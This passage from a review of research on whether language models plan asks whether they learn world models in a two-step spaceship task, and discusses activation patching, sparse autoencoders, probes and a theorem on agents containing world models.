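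Qin and colleagues' results weaken the 2023 verdict's explanation for small structures, because the larger models do represent how the parts connect. But Huang and colleagues' results support it for problems that require a wide search, at least in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested no large proprietary models, so their results don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still have this weakness. Neither study repeated the CogEval prompts or changed a route after the model had learned it.

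### What good performance can prove

There is also a mathematical argument that an agent can't perform well across a wide enough range of goals without knowing the map. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

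Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices for different goals can work out the odds of moving between states. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate is wrong by at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an agent's first action must commit it to one of two outcomes: at most 60 of the next 100 flights reach planet X, or more than 60 do. That action shows which outcome the agent treats as more likely. An observer can then raise or lower the threshold of 60 until the choice changes, and so find the odds that the agent's choices imply.

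The guarantee is useful only for long goals. With P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.68 at depth 2, which rules out very little, but at most 0.07 at depth 100. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful estimate is possible for agents that are good only at reaching a desired state with their next action. Such an agent's choice might show that ship A is more likely than ship B to reach planet X, but ship A's probability could still be 51% or 99%.

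A two-step player doesn't meet the conditions:

| Condition | Does a two-step player meet it? |
|---|---|
| The transition odds are fixed | Yes for the ships, but no if the map includes the aliens' drifting odds |
| The agent succeeds at many different goals | No, it has one goal, collecting treasure |
| The goals have many steps | No, each round has two choices |
| The agent does nearly as well as possible | Yes, but so does a player that picks ships at random |
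| The agent's choices are not random | Roughly, at temperature 0 |

The fourth row is the most damaging, because it means a player can do nearly as well as possible without knowing where the ships go. The last condition matters less now that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has extended the result to agents that choose randomly or see only part of their surroundings, although a randomising agent's choices give a less accurate map.

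Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a map. The agent may not use a map to choose, so it may not plan in the sense used here. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design. For example, a huge table with the right action for every goal and situation would meet the conditions, and an observer could extract the odds from it, although choosing an action from the table involves no looking ahead.

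A researcher could still use this method by running a session with neutral ship names, then offering the language model a series of bets on where the next ten flights will land. If its answers were consistent, the researcher could infer the odds it had learned. If those odds were close to 70/30 and the model still ignored rare transitions when choosing ships, it would have learned the odds but failed to use them.

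### Links and forecasts inside the network

The alternative is to look at the network directly, which Qin and colleagues did by combining internal activity from different prompts. In one experiment, they took a prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol and replaced the activity at the first mention of Beth with activity from "Eve" in a prompt about another family. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so it had stored the structure of the family separately from the names.

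Another of their experiments comes close to testing the difference between a planner and a successor representation. In one prompt Beth is Alice's daughter, and in the other she is Alice's mother. Both prompts then state that Beth has a daughter, Carol, who is therefore Alice's granddaughter in the first and Alice's sister in the second.

Qin and colleagues kept the activity for the first statement from the granddaughter prompt and inserted the activity for the second statement from the sister prompt. If the network had worked out Carol's place in the family while reading, the inserted activity would lead it to answer that she was a sister. If it had stored two separate links and combined them only when asked, it would still answer that she was a granddaughter. The models mostly answered as if she were a granddaughter, but some answers moved towards the other prompt, most clearly in the family-tree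 tasks.

Qin and colleagues relate this late combination of links to model-based planning. It may also explain why long routes are difficult, since the model has to combine all the links after reading the question. But a network that stores links separately should adapt well to a new route, because only one link changes.

Demircan and colleagues found evidence pointing towards stored forecasts. They gave Llama 3 70B a list of 401 words from a random walk through 15 items in three clusters, and asked it to predict each next word. Llama was right 24.3% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 25% of the time, because each item had four neighbours.

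The researchers examined Llama's activity by training sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break complex activity into simpler features. They then compared these features with two representations of the walk. The best matches had a correlation of 0.62 with a successor representation and 0.49 with a table of single-step transitions. When the researchers switched off the feature that best matched the error signal used to learn a successor representation, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

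Llama might therefore store forecasts during a long walk, while the models that Qin and colleagues tested store links from short statements. Both explanations could be right, because the tasks were different and a network could do both. A successor representation also contains information about single steps, so the two correlations overlap. Qin and colleagues have the stronger evidence for their own task, because they changed the activity in ways that would lead to different answers under the two explanations. Demircan and colleagues showed that a feature matters for prediction, but they did not show that Llama would fail after a change of route.

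Their simplified two-step game can't settle the question either. Llama's choices fitted a Q-learning agent better than an agent that valued only immediate rewards (errors of 2,729 and 2,864; lower is better), and much better than one that repeated earlier choices (5,745). But the comparison didn't include a planner. Because the routes were deterministic and the rewards fixed, a planner and an experienced Q-learner would make the same choices. The fit therefore shows that Llama took later rewards into account, but not how.

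Other controls strengthen the evidence for the error signal itself. In the two-step game, switching off an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like those of a Q-learner. In a task on a 5×5 grid, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent. Switching off four features that tracked prediction errors made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off four unrelated features made little difference. The signal isn't evidence of model-free learning in particular, though, because an agent learning a successor representation also needs a prediction error.

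### Signatures of strategy

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort a network's features into groups that become active on similar tasks, and describe what each group does. They identify 270 groups in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. They then have a language model simulate people's decisions, for example in the two-step task, and look for groups linked to particular strategies. They report that these links helped them revise standard models of human choice, and that the revised models predicted new choices better.

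This is evidence that the signatures contain useful information about how people decide. It is not yet evidence that the language model plans, because a model can predict a planner's choices without planning itself, as the debate about Centaur showed. A stronger test would change a signature's activity and measure the effect on the model's own b3. Sun and colleagues used their map in a similar way, adjusting selected groups in Gemma 2 2B, which raised the share of harmful requests it refused on one test from 38.3% to 98.6%. If the same kind of adjustment lowered b3 without making the model's choices more random, the link with planning would be much more convincing.

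### Where choices and internal activity disagree

Behavioural and internal evidence agree best for short chains of relationships. In the study by Qin and colleagues, the larger models correctly inferred unstated relationships, and changing the models' internal activity changed their answers as predicted.

On harder problems, the network may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the model's own judgements. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was widest for predicting the result of an action, where the probe was right 88% of the time. On two of the three kinds of search problem, it was right only about 58% of the time, so the network seems to lack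 much of the information needed for them.

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by finding information in the network that the network doesn't use to make its choices. Still, these results make it risky to conclude from a poor score that a network has no model of the task. A good score can also be misleading, because the planet-name shortcut produces a high b3 without any look-ahead.

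The method of combining activity could test a two-step player directly. A researcher would take a model with public weights, give the ships neutral names and state their usual routes in the prompt. The researcher would run the model on the whole prompt, including the history of flights, and save its activity. The next step would be to replace only the activity for the route statements with activity from a prompt in which the routes are reversed, keep the saved activity for the history, and ask the model for the next ship.

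| How the model chooses | Reversed routes in the text | Reversed routes only in the activity for the route statements |
|---|---|---|
| Connects routes and rewards at the moment of choice | changes ship | changes ship |
| Works out each ship's prospects while reading the history | changes ship | keeps its ship |
| Repeats the ship that last brought treasure | keeps its ship | keeps its ship |

The two planets should clearly differ in value in each history, because otherwise a planner would have little reason to prefer either ship. The researcher should also insert activity from a second prompt with the original routes. If this changes the model's choice, the procedure has disturbed the network, and a change of ship after the reversal would not be evidence of planning.
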